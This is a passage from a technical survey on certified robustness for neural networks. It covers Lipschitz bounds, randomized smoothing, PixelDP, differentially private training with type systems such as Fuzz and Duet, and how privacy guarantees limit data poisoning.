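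The largest gain partly reflects how loose the interval bounds were, since the two methods' bounds differed by up to 467 million. The gain also depended on the size of the region, peaking when the haze could vary by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ranges below 0.001 both methods gave similar bounds, and for large ranges both gave loose ones. The bounds cover changes to a single number, the amount of haze, so they can't certify a radius for arbitrary changes to 784 pixels. Pasado, a later tool by Laurel, Qian and Singh, improved on an existing zonotope analysis by a factor of up to 2,750 on their largest convolutional network.

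### Bounds that hold for most inputs

A local bound covers one region, while a global bound also covers images that would never occur. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, proposes a guarantee between the two. If we draw two inputs at random and they are at most r apart, then with probability at least 1 − ε the network stretches the distance between them by at most a factor of k.

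This requires a model of which inputs are likely. The PROLIP algorithm uses a generator, a network that turns 100 random numbers into a realistic image. PROLIP takes a box of random numbers and computes a box containing every image the generator can make from it. It then uses interval analysis to bound the classifier's sensitivity on those images. Finally, it computes the probability that two random draws both land in the original box.

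PROLIP computed bounds for the MNIST classifier around five random points. When each random number could vary by 0.00001 in either direction, the bounds ranged from 10.7 to 17.5. When it could vary by 0.001, all five bounds were 115, the same as for much larger boxes. With a variation of 0.001, the computed box of images already covered the classifier's entire input range, so the bound was effectively global.

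A full guarantee would need boxes that together cover almost all the probability, but an input is extremely unlikely to land in the boxes tested. If the input is 100 normally distributed numbers, the chance is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ for one of the smallest boxes and below 10⁻³⁰⁰ even for the boxes that already gave the global bound. PROLIP also counts a pair of inputs only if both come from the same box. Mangal and colleagues only sketch the algorithm that would choose the boxes and leave its design as an open problem. Their experiments therefore show how to compute a bound for one box, but they don't establish the probabilistic guarantee for any network.

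### Composing local bounds

PROLIP is also an example of a pipeline, in which the generator's output box becomes the region for the classifier's bound. In general, a local bound can be used in a pipeline only if the previous component keeps its output inside the region. The chain rule becomes:

If f is a-sensitive on region A and maps A into region B, and g is b-sensitive on B, then g after f is (a · b)-sensitive on A.

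Each component therefore has to state its input region and its output region as well as its sensitivity.

Suppose hand-written code doubles a sensor reading x and passes the result y to a small network that computes

g(y) = ReLU(y) + 3 · ReLU(y − 2).

The network is 4-sensitive globally. For y between 0 and 2, the second ReLU is off and the network is 1-sensitive. If the readings stay between 0 and 1, then y stays between 0 and 2, and the pipeline is 2-sensitive. Without this restriction on the readings, the bound would be 2 × 4 = 8.

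Now suppose a reading rises from 1.2 to 1.3. Then y rises from 2.4 to 2.6, and the output rises from 3.6 to 4.4. This change of 0.8 is four times what the local bound would allow. Both sensitivities were correct, but the local bound did not apply because the readings had left the region.

The region also has to contain the disturbed reading. A reading of 0.95 is in range, but a disturbance of 0.1 can push it to 1.05. To allow for disturbances of that size, the original readings have to stay between 0.1 and 0.9.

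The hand-written code could enforce the region by clipping y to between 0 and 2. Clipping is 1-sensitive, so the pipeline would be 2-sensitive for all readings, but every reading above 1 would then produce the same output.

The shape of the region matters too. Suppose a component outputs pairs of the form (t, 1 − t), with t between 0 and 1, and the next component computes 10 · ReLU(u + v − 1.5) from a pair (u, v). The two numbers always add to 1, so the output is always 0. But the smallest box containing these pairs is the unit square, which includes (1, 1). On that box the second component has an L2 sensitivity of 10√2, or about 14. A zonotope would preserve the relationship between the two numbers and give a sensitivity of 0.

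### Using the result as a signature

A type checker can use a global bound from LipSDP directly. If the analysis gives √ρ = 6 for a network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the network's signature is !6 R⁷⁸⁴ ⊸ R¹⁰ with L2 distances. The typing rules need no other information about the network, but the signature is only as reliable as the solver, which rounds its calculations.

Local bounds would need types for regions, such as "784 numbers between 0 and 1". Refinement types, which add logical conditions to ordinary types, are one way to write them. Region types fit the theory well, because a region with the usual distances is still a metric space. The checker would also have to confirm that each output region lies inside the next component's input region. For boxes, it would only need to compare endpoints.

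Cutting a network into parts can lose precision even if every part's signature is exact. Suppose we cut the absolute-value network after its ReLUs. The first part turns x into the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) and has a sensitivity of exactly 1. The second part adds the two numbers and has a sensitivity of exactly √2. The checker multiplies these sensitivities to get about 1.41, while LipSDP gives 1 for the whole network. The second part's signature has to cover the case where both numbers rise together, which the first part never produces.

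Analysing both parts together avoids this loss, but any change then requires repeating the whole analysis, whereas separate signatures let a team re-analyse only the part it changed. Teams can limit the loss by placing boundaries where a single number passes from one component to the next. A single number can vary along only one direction, although the two components may still reach their maximum sensitivity at different inputs.

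## The case for adding noise

Building a bound into a network and analysing a trained one both require access to the network's weights. A third method only requires running the network. The idea comes from differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes a vote. Two images that differ slightly are hard to tell apart after noise is added to both, so the votes come out nearly the same, however erratic the network is.

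### PixelDP

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. A random function A then has the privacy property for changes of size L if, for all images x and x′ at most L apart and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) is in S) + δ.

Their method, PixelDP, gives a network this property by cutting it in two:

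1. The first part, g, computes g(x). It needs a known sensitivity Δ.
2. A noise layer adds independent random noise to each entry of g(x), in proportion to Δ · L / ε.
3. The second part, h, turns the noisy values into a score for each label. It needs no bound at all.
4. The system repeats this with fresh noise, averages each label's scores and answers with the highest average.

Laplace noise is used when the distance between outputs of g is measured in L1, and it gives δ = 0. Gaussian noise is used with L2 distance and needs a positive δ, because the ratio between two shifted Gaussian curves grows without limit far from their centres.

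The second part needs no bound because of a property of differential privacy called post-processing. For any set S of score vectors, let T be the set of noisy values that h maps into S. The scores land in S exactly when the noisy values land in T. The privacy inequality holds for every set, including T, so it also holds for the scores. This is true however large h is and whether or not it is smooth. But h must not receive x by another route, such as a residual connection that skips the noise layer.

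The designer chooses where in the network to add the noise. If it is added to the image itself, g leaves the image unchanged and Δ is 1. If it is added after the first layer, Δ is that layer's operator norm. Any deeper, Δ must again be bounded by the product of the layers' norms, so Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early. For ImageNet, they added it inside an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder in front of an existing classifier called Inception. They also had to control g's weights during training, because training would otherwise enlarge them until the noise had little effect and the stated Δ was wrong.

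### When the answer cannot change

Let s(x) be a label's average score over the noise, where every score lies between 0 and 1. This average equals the area under the curve P(score > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Applying the privacy inequality at each t gives

s(x) ≤ e^ε · s(x′) + δ,

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. If the winning label has average a and a rival has average b, a change of size L can lower the winner to (a − δ)/e^ε at worst and raise the rival to e^ε · b + δ at worst. The winner stays ahead if the first number exceeds the second, which rearranges to

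a > e^(2ε) · b + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

With δ = 0 and averages of 0.9 and 0.1, the condition is e^(2ε) < 9, so ε must be below about 1.10. A nonzero δ adds no chance that the robustness guarantee fails, though people often describe δ as the chance that privacy fails. Scores never exceed 1, so a privacy failure can shift an average by at most δ, and the condition already allows for that shift.

### Noise as a type

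Fuzz writes ○A for the type of random results with values in A. In this section the distance between two such results is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, without dividing by ε. Laplace noise then has the signature

Laplace[ε] : !ε R ⊸ ○R,

so a smaller ε means more noise and a lower sensitivity. *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* gives the two rules for chaining random steps.

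Sampling: if Γ ⊢ e₁ : ○A and Δ, z :∞ A ⊢ e₂ : ○B, then Γ + Δ ⊢ (draw z from e₁, then run e₂) : ○B. (Here Δ is a context.)

Return: if Γ ⊢ e : A, then ∞Γ ⊢ return e : ○A.

The infinity in the sampling rule expresses post-processing, since e₂ can use the sample z in any way without weakening the guarantee. The infinity in the return rule applies to values without noise, because two different fixed values, viewed as distributions, have no outcome in common and are therefore infinitely far apart.

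Here is PixelDP as a typed program, with a 2-sensitive g that outputs a single number.

| Line | Sensitivity in x |
|---|---|
| a = g(x) | 2 |
| draw z from Laplace[0.5](a) | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| return h(z) | 0, because h uses only z |
| whole program | 1 + 0 = 1 |

If x moves by 0.1, the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. With average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 1.10. If the last line were h(z, x), the return rule would make the program infinitely sensitive to x, so a type checker would catch a connection that skips the noise. For a vector, the program draws noise for each entry and the sampling rule adds the entries' bounds, which is why Laplace noise goes with L1 distance.

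Gaussian noise fits less neatly. The distance that corresponds to ε and δ together violates the triangle inequality, and doubling the change in the input does not simply double δ. The paper therefore attaches both numbers to the output type and rounds input distances up to whole numbers:

Gaussian[ε, δ] : ⌈R⌉ ⊸ ○₍ε,δ₎ R.

Chaining two such steps adds their ε's and their δ's. The rounding suits databases, where distances are already whole numbers. For images, one would have to choose an attack size as the unit, and a change of half that size would count as a full unit.

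Other distances between distributions have similar rules. Statistical distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it limits how far any label's probability can move, and it adds up when steps are chained. For the Hellinger distance, wunder and colleagues keep the sensitivities on the inputs, which gives each input its own bound.

### Randomized smoothing

PixelDP's certificates are much smaller than they could be. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that Gaussian noise can guarantee. Its smoothed classifier adds noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel and answers with the label the network is most likely to give the noisy image.

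Let p(x) be the probability that the network gives the noisy image a certain label. We want to bound how far p can fall when x moves by an L2 distance r. The noisy images are distributed around x, so moving x shifts their distribution. In the worst case, the network gives the label exactly where the density falls by the largest factor. The ratio of the new density to the old depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the move, so that region is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move.

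Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. If the boundary is a distance t ahead of x, then p(x) = Φ(t/σ). After the move the boundary is only t − r ahead, and the probability is Φ((t − r)/σ). No other network with the same p(x) does worse, so in general

Φ⁻¹(p(x′)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − r/σ.

Swapping x and x′ in the same argument gives the opposite inequality. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore 1/σ-sensitive for L2 distance for any network, trained or untrained. For σ = 0.5 and an image of 784 pixels, it has the signature !2 R⁷⁸⁴ ⊸ R.

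The certified radius follows from the margin, as it does for other networks with a known bound. The winner's transformed score can fall by r/σ while the runner-up's rises by r/σ, so the answer is stable for

r < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two labels' probabilities. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the transformed scores are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it would be 1.16.

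For the same noise and the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, PixelDP's condition certifies a radius of at most about 0.20, and statistical distance gives 0.52. Cohen and colleagues proved that 0.64 is the largest radius that can be certified from the probabilities alone, because for any change larger than this, some network has these probabilities at x and a different answer after the change.

The guarantee is weak for L-infinity distance. An L2 radius of 0.64 covers an L-infinity change of 0.023 in an image of 784 pixels, but only 0.0017 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is less than half a brightness step. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that a large family of noise distributions has this problem.

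### What the noise costs

For a large network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability. This limit is too high at most 0.1% of the time. They assume the worst case, in which one other label has all the remaining probability. If the lower limit is not above one half, the system abstains.

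More samples give a larger radius, up to a point. If 90% of the votes agree and σ = 0.5, then 1,000 samples certify a radius of about 0.56 and 100,000 certify about 0.63. The largest possible radius, reached when every vote agrees, is 2.46σ with 1,000 samples and 3.81σ with 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but the system abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force abstentions inside the certified radius by pushing the vote close to a tie.

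Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security, and that lowering it takes many more samples. But in the example with 100,000 samples and 90% agreement, cutting the allowed failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same samples lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. The rate never reaches zero, however, and Lecuyer and colleagues point out that an attacker can improve the odds by submitting the same image repeatedly. The number of samples is a more serious obstacle for large models, because the model must run once for each. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

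The network also has to classify noisy images correctly, and ordinary networks can't. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for PixelDP's Laplace noise on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. A network trained without noise reached a certified accuracy of 10.6%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Training on noisy images raised this to 55.7%. The paper's method reaches 86.1%, but it replaces the network with a linear approximation near each input, so its certificates also depend on how accurate that approximation is.

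Another solution is to put a denoiser, usually an image-generating diffusion model, in front of an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because denoising is post-processing, but the method works well only for moderate noise. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that gets 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right. With one-step denoising, the share of pictures classified correctly with a certified radius above zero was 62.0% for σ = 1 and 26.8% for σ = 2.

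Using a single σ for all images is also a compromise, since less noise works better for small radii and more noise for large ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each image in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Their method improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by a relative 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1, and used about 60% more computation.

### Certified accuracy

PixelDP produced the first certified results on ImageNet. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives a recent figure for randomized smoothing with a standard residual network.

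| Source | L2 radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, 2018 | 0.09 | 59% | about 300 |
| Lecuyer and colleagues, 2018 | 0.2 | 40% | about 300 |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.5 | 49% | about 100,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 1 | 37% | about 100,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 2 | 19% | about 100,000 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026 | 0.14 | 56.1% | 2,000 |

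These numbers are the best argument for noise. At a radius of 0.14, smoothing certifies about 15 percentage points more ImageNet images than the largest LipNeXt. The lead is about the same at a radius of 1, where the smoothing result is seven years older and comes from a sample of 500 images. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its certificates do not depend on random sampling.

Zargarbashi and colleagues try to keep most of the benefit of smoothing with fewer runs. They replace the certificate with a simpler test, such as whether the top score exceeds a threshold, and use unlabelled images to set the threshold. In their ImageNet experiment, this cut the total number of runs from 2,000 to 51, including 50 to choose the label. 56.1% of images passed the simpler test, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing (counting wrong labels as well as right ones).

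The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future images will pass the test even though an attacker has changed their label, but this guarantees nothing about any particular image. A service that can tolerate a known error rate might accept this, but a type checker can't use it as a signature, because a signature has to hold for every pair of inputs.

### Several random stages

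Composition is simple when only one stage is noisy. Suppose 3-sensitive code prepares the image for a smoothed classifier with a certified radius of 0.64. The radius at the start of the pipeline is then 0.64/3, or about 0.21. Changes to the input within that radius don't change the classifier's label, so the code after the classifier needs no sensitivity bound.

A later stage may also go back to the original image. For example, the first stage could use a noisy copy to find the important part of a picture, and the second could read that part again with fresh noise. Each reading gives away some information about the image. Lyu and colleagues account for this with a newer form of differential privacy, which describes a random step by how well the best statistical test could tell two inputs apart. It reproduces the exact radius of Cohen and colleagues, and for stages with noise σ₁, σ₂ and so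 on, the radius formula holds with a combined σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two stages that each add noise with σ = 0.5 have a combined σ of 0.35, so the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.45. With four such stages, the combined σ is 0.25 and the radius is 0.32. Adding the stages' sensitivities directly, as the sampling rule in Fuzz does, would give half that radius. The formula for the combined σ can't be improved, because averaging four copies of the input with independent noise of 0.5 gives one copy with noise of 0.25.

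Lyu and colleagues defended against L-infinity changes in two stages. The first stage computes a mask that hides irrelevant pixels, so the second stage can use less noise. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to 1.6 percentage points. Shpilevskiy and colleagues extended the accounting to 20 denoising steps that each use the original image, with a running total that cuts off access when the noise budget is used up. At σ = 2, with both methods using five votes per noise sample, theirs certified 32.0% of images and an earlier one certified 31.2%, a difference of two images on a test set of 250. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats noise in training and noise at prediction time as parts of one random procedure.

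If each stage finishes its vote before the next one starts, the pipeline's radius is instead the smallest of the stages' radii. In the method of Sun and colleagues, the first stage votes on which σ to use and the second classifies the image with that σ. If the first vote is stable within a radius of 0.8 and the second within 0.6, both are stable within 0.6. The pipeline's chance of a false certificate is at most the sum of the stages' chances, even if their errors are related. Two stages at 0.05% each therefore give at most 0.1%, while ten stages at 0.1% each could reach 1%. Keeping the total for ten stages at 0.1% would mean holding each to 0.01%.

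## The case for typing the training procedure

The noise that randomized smoothing adds to images was first used on databases, and a network's training records are also a database. Adding noise to the training procedure can guarantee a limit on how much the trained model depends on any one record. This protects the people in the data and limits what an attacker can achieve by tampering with a few records. Type systems such as Fuzz suit this task well because Reed and Pierce designed them for programs that take a database as input.

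### Why clipping gives any network a bound

A network's loss measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient for a dataset is the average of the gradients for its examples.

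In a deep network, one unusual example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so replacing it can change the average gradient by any amount. Clipping prevents this by limiting each example's gradient to a chosen L2 length C and scaling down any that are longer to length C.

Suppose C = 1 and two examples have the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). Now replace the first example with one whose gradient is (−300, −400). Clipping scales this to (−0.6, −0.8), so the sum becomes (−0.3, −0.4), which is a distance of 2 from the old sum. In general, replacing a record moves the sum by at most 2C, and adding or removing one moves it by at most C, however the network computed the gradients.

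### One private training step, line by line

*Duet* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2019) expresses this argument in types. It has a type for raw data in which any two different numbers are at distance 1, whether they differ by 0.1 or by 1,000. The distance between two tables of such numbers can then be the number of rows in which they differ. With this distance, a neural network's gradient function is 1-sensitive in the data because it handles each row separately, so changing one row of data changes at most one row of gradients.

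These are the types for a step on m examples with C = 1:

| Line | Distance on the result | Sensitivity in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute each example's gradient | number of rows that differ | 1 |
| Clip each gradient to length 1 | number of rows that differ | 1 |
| Convert the rows to ordinary vectors | L2 | 1 |
| Add up the rows | L2 | 1 |
| Divide by m | L2 | 1/m |

The program then adds Gaussian noise scaled in proportion to 1/m, which makes the result (ε, δ)-differentially private. Subtracting the noisy gradient from the weights is post-processing, so it uses no more of the privacy budget. The gradient has infinite sensitivity to the current weights, but this does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because those weights depend on the data only through the noisy results of earlier steps.

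The conversion line gives a sensitivity that is too small by a factor of two under Duet's own definition of distance, which counts replaced records. Changing a clipped gradient from 1 to −1 changes only one row but moves the result by 2. The noise is half of what the guarantee requires, and the true ε is twice the stated one. A sensitivity of 1 would be correct for adding or removing a record while m stays fixed. The type checker can't find this error because the conversion is a built-in operation whose signature it doesn't check.

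Training repeats the step many times, and the total privacy loss depends heavily on how the losses from each step are added up. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Simple addition gives a total ε of 1. Duet's rule for loops uses a sharper theorem, which gives about 0.30 for a total δ of 0.00002. Duet also supports zero-concentrated differential privacy, a newer accounting method that suits Gaussian noise. With the same noise and total δ, this method gives an ε of about 0.024. Using a random batch at each step reduces the privacy loss further, because any given record is usually not in the batch.

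Near and colleagues ran the type checker on nine programs of 21 to 125 lines, including one with clipped gradients for neural networks. Checking each program took less than 4 milliseconds, and the privacy bounds the checker derived matched or improved on those in published handwritten proofs. They also trained models on four datasets of 10,000 to 70,000 records and found that the newer accounting methods gave much more accurate models for the same privacy guarantee. But they trained these models with methods for simpler, convex problems, so the results don't show how accurate a privately trained neural network would be.

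### Bounding the gradients without clipping

Clipping requires the program to process each example's gradient separately, which takes time and memory. Someone also has to choose C, and shortening the largest gradients biases their average. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna et al., 2023) instead uses networks whose architecture keeps the gradients small.

The product of weights and inputs has only a local bound, so Béthune and colleagues limit both. They keep the length of every input below X and rescale each weight matrix after every step so that its norm is at most 1. They also choose a loss that is L-sensitive in the network's scores. The size of the gradient for one layer's weights is then at most L times the sensitivity of all the later layers times the length of that layer's input. For 1-sensitive layers without biases, this bound is at most L · X.

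For the widely used cross-entropy loss, L is √2. If X is 10, each layer's gradient has length at most 14.1. With four layers, the whole gradient has length at most √4 × 14.1 ≈ 28.3. If all four layers were 2-sensitive, the bound would be eight times larger, and so would the noise.

Béthune and colleagues compared the two methods on nine tabular datasets with ε = 1. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Clipping scored higher on six datasets, lower on two, and tied on one. The scores were within about a point on seven of the nine. On the other two, the new method scored 82.2% against clipping's 90.0%, and 75.1% against 66.8%. The new method trained 1.2 to 14 times faster. These are the best results from a search over many settings, and the stated ε doesn't include the privacy loss from that search.

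The method's weakness is that the noise depends on the bound rather than the actual gradients. In the network that did best on CIFAR-10, the gradients in the last layer reached 30% to 50% of their bound, but those in earlier layers stayed below 10%. Large batches help because the sensitivity of the average gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size.

### What follows for poisoned data

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training records to make the finished model misbehave, for example by misclassifying a particular image. Training with ε-differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record, and because ε-differential privacy is a sensitivity property, the guarantee extends to several. Each changed record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changed records multiply it by at most e^(kε).

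Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misclassifies the image. The table shows how high an attacker can raise that chance.

| Changed records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 2.7% | no useful limit |
| 40 | 55% | no useful limit |

If the guarantee includes a δ, the δ also grows with the number of changes. Two changes give (1 + e^ε) · δ, and k changes give (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ. For ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and four changes, the δ term adds only 0.003 percentage points.

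Published values of ε show how small these guarantees can be. The tabular models of Béthune and colleagues have ε = 1, and their main definition counts added and removed records, so the guarantee covers about four added records, or two altered ones, even for a dataset of 239,428 examples. Their private CIFAR-10 models have ε = 20. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, the guarantee offers practically no protection against even one poisoned record.

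These limits apply to the chance of a bad outcome, so a single training run can still turn out badly. A developer could instead train many models, each with fresh noise, and let them vote. PixelDP's condition then applies, with the dataset in place of the image. If two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and δ is negligible, changing k records can't change the winning label while kε is below 1.10. This allows ten changed records for ε = 0.1 and one for ε = 1, but training many models would take a lot of compute.

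### Stability without added noise

Ordinary training is also random, because stochastic gradient descent bases each step on a randomly chosen example. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proved that this can be enough to make training stable, meaning that replacing one training example only slightly changes the expected loss on any new example. A stable procedure can't overfit much, since its result doesn't depend heavily on any particular example.

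The proof compares two training runs whose datasets, each of n examples, differ in only one example. Both runs make the same random choices, a technique called coupling. Let d be the distance between their weights, α the step size and G the largest gradient norm.

- With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an example that the datasets share. If the loss is convex and smooth and α is small enough, this step doesn't increase d.
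- With probability 1/n, they pick the example that differs. Each run moves by at most αG, so d grows by at most 2αG.

On average, then, d grows by at most 2αG/n per step. After T steps it is at most 2αGT/n, so the expected losses differ by at most 2αG²T/n. With n = 50,000, α = 0.01, G = 1 and T = 100,000, the difference is at most 0.04. A worst-case analysis must assume that every step picks the changed example, which gives a useless bound of 2,000.

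Fuzz's types can't express this averaging. *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2017) develops a relational program logic for it, a set of rules for proving statements about two runs of a program. Each statement bounds the average final distance between the runs by a · d + b, where d is the initial distance. The added b accounts for the occasional step on a changed example. If the next part of the program has the bound a′ · d + b′, the two parts together have the bound a′ · (a · d + b) + b′. Barthe and colleagues used the logic to prove the stability of two versions of stochastic gradient descent and checked their main proofs in the proof assistant EasyCrypt. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2019) proves the same property with simpler reasoning. Both methods require a person to construct the proof, whereas a Fuzz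 type checker works automatically.

With such a bound, a developer could also make training private by adding noise only once, to the finished weights. Duet includes a program that does this for convex losses.

Deep networks break the assumptions that the loss is convex and smooth and that its gradients are bounded. A loss is convex if its value halfway between any two settings of the weights is at most the average of its values at those settings. It is smooth if its gradient has finite sensitivity to the weights. ReLU networks are not smooth, because the gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off. The length of their gradients also has no upper bound G unless something limits the weights and inputs.

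A network with two weights shows why convexity matters. Suppose it computes w₁ · w₂ · x and is trained to return 1 when x is 1. The loss, (w₁w₂ − 1)², is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), so it is not convex. Training with small steps leads from (0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1) and from (−0.01, −0.01) to (−1, −1), so the two weight vectors end up 100 times as far apart as they started. Both trained networks compute the same function, so the distance between weight vectors can greatly overstate the difference in behaviour.

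If the loss is smooth but not convex, each shared step can multiply d by as much as 1 + αβ, where β is the gradient's sensitivity in the weights. With α = 0.01 and β = 10, this factor is 1.1, which compounds to about 10⁴¹ over 1,000 steps. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, the compounded factor grows only as a power of T.

Differentially private training avoids the problem because the guarantee for each noisy step holds whatever weights the previous steps produced. It also implies stability, since with privacy parameter ε and a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the expected loss by at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is about 0.095 for ε = 0.1. This bound holds for any network, but the noise makes the model less accurate.

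### Changes to the deployed model's input

A bound on training says nothing about how the finished model reacts to a disturbed image. It compares two models trained on different data, while a certificate of the kind Brau and colleagues describe compares one model's answers to different inputs. For 784-pixel images and ten labels, the types keep the two apart:

train : !ε db ⊸ ○W

predict : W → !L R⁷⁸⁴ ⊸ R¹⁰

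Here W is the type of the weights, ε limits the effect of the training data, and L limits the effect of the image. Neither number determines the other. For example, a procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same erratic network has ε = 0, so it is perfectly private and impossible to poison, but the network's L could be in the millions.

The networks of Béthune and colleagues have both kinds of bound, because limiting each layer's norm limits L as well as the gradients. Even so, their CIFAR-10 results show how independent the two guarantees are. Two networks trained with different settings of the loss function had the same privacy guarantee. One classified 47.4% of test images correctly but had a certified robust accuracy of 0.0% at an L2 radius of 4/255. The other classified 38.4% correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 30.9% at the same radius.

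Some attacks change both the training data and the input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons training records so that the network learns to respond to a small mark, then later adds that mark to an image. A guarantee against such an attack has to cover both changes together.

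## Which components have no finite bound

A product bound is finite only if every factor is finite, and several common operations have no finite sensitivity. Some get steeper without limit, as squaring does. Others jump, so two inputs can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay a fixed distance apart.

| Operation | Two nearby inputs | Outputs | Usual repair | Sensitivity after the repair | Cost |
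|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product x · y | (1000, 0) and (1000, 0.1) | 0 and 100 | clip both inputs to between −B and B | B in each input | all larger inputs look the same |
| Division 1/x, for positive x | 0.001 and 0.002 | 1000 and 500 | replace x with c when x is below c | 1/c² | wrong answers below c |
| Threshold, x > 0 | −0.001 and 0.001 | 0 and 1 | rise from 0 to 1 over a width w | 1/w | partial answers near the threshold |
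| Argmax (the label with the top score) | scores (0.501, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.501) | first label and second label | pass on the scores | 1 | the next component must accept scores |

Restricting the inputs to a bounded range gives a finite bound for the product, but not for the other three or for the square root. The square root is infinitely steep at zero. For example, raising the input from 0 to 0.0001 raises the output from 0 to 0.01.

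Sometimes a later step makes the sensitivity finite. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at v metres per second, so it has 20/v seconds until a collision. This time has no finite sensitivity in v, because v can be close to zero. But if the braking code treats every time above 10 seconds as 10, the result changes only at speeds above 2 metres per second, and the combined calculation is 5-sensitive. A type checker that handles the division and the cap separately still gets an infinite bound, so the programmer has to give the combination its own signature.

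Softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, as a compromise between the scores and a hard choice. Dividing the scores by a small number t first brings the result closer to a hard choice, but raises the sensitivity from 1/2 to 1/(2t), which is 50 for t = 0.01. Adding noise before the hard choice is another way to get a guarantee.

### Branches that agree at the boundary

A test on a real number is a threshold, but a program that contains one need not jump. Consider this braking rule:

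if gap < 10 then brake = 10 − gap, else brake = 0.

Both branches give 0 when the gap is 10, so the rule is 1-sensitive. More generally, suppose each branch is L-sensitive on its own inputs and the two agree wherever the test switches. If x and y take different branches, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point a, and

distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · distance(x, a) + L · distance(a, y) = L · distance(x, y).

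In papers from 2010 to 2012, Chaudhuri and colleagues used this idea in a proof system for the Lipschitz continuity of programs. An if-statement requires a proof of a bound for each branch and a proof that the branches agree at the boundary. Loops are harder because a small change in the input can change the number of rounds. Campion and colleagues, whose rules generalize this system, require either a limit on the number of rounds or a continuity condition on the distance.

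Fuzz can't use the agreement because it treats the two results of a test as infinitely far apart, and its types don't record that the gap was close to 10 in both runs. The types also describe how fast each branch's result changes but not what the result is. The checker therefore can't determine that 10 − gap equals 0 at the boundary, which requires arithmetic on the program's values.

Fuzz programmers therefore rely on built-in operations with trusted signatures, such as the one that sorts two numbers. ReLU and max pooling are also branches that agree at the boundary, so a checker for neural networks can treat them the same way. A proof system like that of Chaudhuri and colleagues could establish these signatures instead of assuming them.

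If the branches disagree slightly, a weaker bound is still possible. Suppose the first branch of the braking rule returned 12 − gap. The output would jump by 2 at the boundary, and changing the gap by d could change the output by up to d + 2. If that output went into a 3-sensitive network, the scores could move by 6 however small the change in the gap. Small jumps also arise when rounding sends a program down the wrong branch, and Campion and colleagues cite an analysis that bounds the resulting error.

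### Why attention has no bound

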